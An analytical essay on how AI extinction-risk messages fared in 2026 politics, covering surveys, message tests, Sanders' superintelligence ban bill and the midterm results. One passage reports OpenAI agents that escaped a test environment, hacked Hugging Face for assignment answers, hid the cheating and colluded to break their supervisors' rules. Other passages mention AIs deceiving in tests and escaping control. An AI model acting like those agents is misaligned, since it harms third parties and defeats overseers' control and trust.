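This is good evidence that politicians will put their names to the first claim. It also shows that the experts who warned ControlAI were wrong about at least some politicians. But lawmakers who agree to a meeting are probably more open to the message than those who don't, and 112 is less than 7 per cent of Britain's legislators, counting the House of Lords and the devolved parliaments. The statement leaves out the second claim and asks for regulation, which is weaker than a ban. Supporting a statement is also much easier than voting for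 a law that a large industry opposes.

Holden Karnofsky, then joint chief executive of the funder Open Philanthropy and now at Anthropic, had considered in January 2023 which messages are dangerous to spread on their own. One was that AI will soon be extremely powerful, because a government or investor who hears only that may decide to build it first. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* had a similar effect, since it warned about the danger but was part of the reason people founded OpenAI.

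Karnofsky was also wary of spreading the message that AI is dangerous without explaining how, or while explaining only the risks that are easiest to understand. People who understand the danger poorly may relax too early. If they think the problem is that chatbots give out instructions for making weapons, they will be reassured when the chatbots start to refuse, although a system that deceives its developers might also refuse.

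He preferred messages that contain the difficult part, for example that a misaligned AI could be in conflict with all of humanity, that AI systems might behave well in tests in order to deceive, and that developers should show a system is safe before they deploy it. These messages correspond closely to the second and third claims, the two most often missing in 2026.

His first warning matters less now than in 2023, because the race he hoped not to encourage is well under way, but the second still applies. When advertisers say AI is dangerous and then talk about children online, viewers learn to judge safety by what happens to children online.

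Direct warnings may also lead some people to violence. In April 2026, San Francisco police arrested a 20-year-old man on suspicion of throwing a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, and he had reportedly written online about existential risk. One case can't show that such warnings cause violence. Transformer argues that political organising gives frightened people a better alternative, and points out that decades of climate warnings have led to few attacks on oil executives.

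### What surveys and message tests have found

In 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI, surveyed about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. According to Transformer, existential risk ranked last among their concerns about AI in every demographic group. Women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men.

A later paper from the same organisation, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), reports a test of messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk had the least, again in every group. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find the message unrelated to their own lives. It argues that campaigns on everyday harms can make politicians take the larger risks more seriously.

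The test supports only the first half of that argument. It measured how people responded to a message, but did not follow them to see whether a message about jobs later made them care about extinction. It is also hard to separate the effect of a message's subject from the effect of how well it was written. Seismic has since endorsed the declaration, so it has a stake in the broad approach, although its own results may have led it to do so.

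Alfour's experience contradicts this less than it seems to. Extinction may be a good subject for a briefing even if it is a poor one for an advertisement. His colleagues could spend a whole meeting with a lawmaker and answer objections, whereas most voters see a political message for a few seconds.

Some critics worry that extinction warnings distract people from harms AI is already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, published in 2025. Participants read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its present effects or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Throughout, participants were more worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

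This is fairly strong evidence that the two worries don't compete in a person's mind after they read some headlines. They may still compete for space in a bill or time in a campaign. Leicht's fear that jobs and data centres will push out extinction is about this political competition, which an experiment on individual readers can't settle.

When pollsters ask about superintelligence directly, large majorities want to stop it. In autumn 2025, a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults found that 64 per cent wanted no superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or none ever. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* reports a newer poll in which 69 per cent agreed that developers should be prohibited from building superintelligence until there was scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support, while 9 per cent disagreed. Both polls come from supporters of a ban, and people tend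 to agree with reasonable-sounding statements, but the 60-point gap in the newer poll is too large for wording alone to explain.

These polls are compatible with Seismic's results, because a voter can support a ban when asked and never think about it again. Politicians have to consider how many voters would change their vote over the ban. Suppose 3 per cent of its supporters would, but 30 per cent of its opponents would, because many of them work in the industry or invest in it. A candidate who backed the ban would gain about 2.1 per cent of voters (69% × 3%) and lose about 2.7 per cent (9% × 30%). If a campaign persuaded another 1 per cent of supporters to change their vote over the ban, the candidate would break even.

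### From Coxon's resignation to the election

The direct message about extinction risk reached its largest audience two months before the election. On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had trained models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The post had 104 million views by the next day, according to *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026).

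Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). That is close to the third claim, and it comes from someone whose job is to solve the problem. Coxon's most quoted sentences focus on how irresponsible the two companies were, so a reader who saw only those might conclude that a more responsible company would be safe.

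Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* that security experts were less alarmed and thought the incidents so far called for tighter oversight rather than panic.

Sanders had used one of those incidents when he announced his bill on 3 September. During a safety exercise, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to their assignment. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' rules. The incident makes the second claim much easier to explain, because OpenAI plainly didn't want its agents to attack another company, but it doesn't show that such agents could kill anyone.

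On 15 September Sanders spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, a Washington conference on AI laws. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that by the time he and Casar introduced the bill on 23 September, calls for a pause had come from both industry and government. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, told reporters that the most likely outcome of the current path was an "existential catastrophe for humanity". Sanders said he didn't want an AI that might act "independently of human control".

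Yet campaigns' paid advertisements were mostly about bills and corruption. Tech Oversight points out that campaigns test messages carefully before they spend large sums on them. If so, the choice is some evidence that strategists expected messages about extinction to win fewer votes, which would agree with Seismic's results. It isn't conclusive, because many campaigns had planned their advertising before September and may not have had time to test new messages.

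### Why a Democratic wave says little about the message

On 3 November, Democrats won by far more than most people had expected. Hashim reported the next day that they might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats. On 5 November, the Future of Life Institute published a statement by its head of US policy titled *The pro-human movement is winning* (Kleinman, 2026).

Candidates who talked about AI did well, but so did Democrats who didn't. Voters were angry about prices, corruption and a war with Iran. Merchant, who thinks AI mattered a good deal, accepts that most voters weren't talking about it on election day. Campaigns also ran their technology advertisements mainly in the closest races. Tech Oversight found them in 86 per cent of the Senate contests rated as toss-ups, which a national swing is most likely to decide.

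Tomorrow Together, a political action committee, supports candidates who want to regulate AI and data centres. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that its candidates won all six races in which it spent money. In an ordinary year, six candidates with even chances would all win less than 2 per cent of the time. But if the electoral wave gave each candidate a 90 per cent chance, all six would win 53 per cent of the time even if their message on AI regulation had no effect. If the message raised each candidate's chance to 95 per cent, all six would win 74 per cent of the time. Six wins would therefore multiply the odds that the message helped by only about 1.4.

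The industry's losses are hard to interpret for the same reason. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans backed by pro-AI committees lost. A Republican who lost by 12 points in a year when the party collapsed would probably have lost without that money too. Ohio is slightly better evidence. Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who won the Senate race there, made his opponent's support for data centres a main theme of his campaign, and Merchant says that even Republicans admitted it worked.

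A proper test would compare candidates who used the message with similar candidates who did not. If Democrats gained eight points in most districts and nine where they talked about AI, the message could explain at most one point. Even that point might come from better candidates or larger budgets, unless campaigns had chosen at random where to run the ads.

The exit poll that Hiscott and Hendrycks cite doesn't show how many voters feared extinction, because its question combined AI with data centres. Someone who feared extinction and someone who feared a noisy building next door would have given the same answer. In the poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and more said the same of corruption, the cost of living and the war. Merchant argued online with an industry lobbyist about a figure of 23 per cent, presumably the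 share who called AI and data centres crucial. The lobbyist said it was the lowest of the five issues in the poll and Merchant said that nearly one in four was a lot, which can both be true.

The ballot measures are the best evidence of what voters wanted, because people voted on them separately from the candidates. The results show broad opposition to local data centres, but they give almost no evidence about whether voters accept any of the four claims.

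The election may still lead to laws that address extinction risk more than the campaign did. Hashim expects Congress to pass tough safety standards early in 2027, with mandatory testing and approval for the most powerful models, though President Trump would have to sign the bill. Voters who were thinking about electricity would then have elected a Congress that acts on extinction risk. That would require legislators who understand the risk and want to deal with it, and their voters might not notice if they dropped the issue.

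The lopsided advertising also suggests that the issue could become partisan in the years after that. Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, both oppose data centres, so it is not partisan yet. But Democrats used the message more than four times as often as Republicans, and climate campaigners have found how easily a new Congress can undo a law that only one party supports.

### Who controls AI, or whether anyone can

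Safety groups and populists were on the same side for most of 2026, but they disagree about the source of the danger. Populists such as McCoy think the wrong people control AI, while groups such as ControlAI think nobody will be able to control it once it is capable enough. Both oppose what the companies are doing now, and they can use words such as "control" and "accountability" without noticing that they mean different things by them.

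The disagreement matters when someone proposes a remedy. If the trouble is billionaires, the government could tax them, break up their companies or take the companies over. A publicly owned laboratory that shared its profits and answered to Congress would address most of the populist complaint. According to the third and fourth claims, a superintelligence from that laboratory would be just as likely to escape human control as one from Anthropic. The project could even be harder to stop, because the government would be regulating its own work.

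The organisers of the declaration have tried to combine the two views. Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, has for years warned mainly about extinction risk, but when he launched the declaration he spoke of harm to children, lost jobs and power in the hands of "a handful of billionaires and their machines". Those concerns are compatible with his older ones, and a company racing its rivals does have reasons to cut corners. But a supporter who knew only that speech would not object to superintelligence if it were better managed.

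Some safety advocates also think it matters who owns the AI. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe a dispute in November over whether to persuade developers to stop making AI more capable or to keep the most responsible ones in the lead. The second strategy makes sense only if a careful company is much less likely than a careless one to lose control of its AI. Its supporters can argue that a careful leader would have time to find a method of control that doesn't exist yet. Yudkowsky and Soares think no company is close to finding one, so they see little benefit in choosing which company leads.
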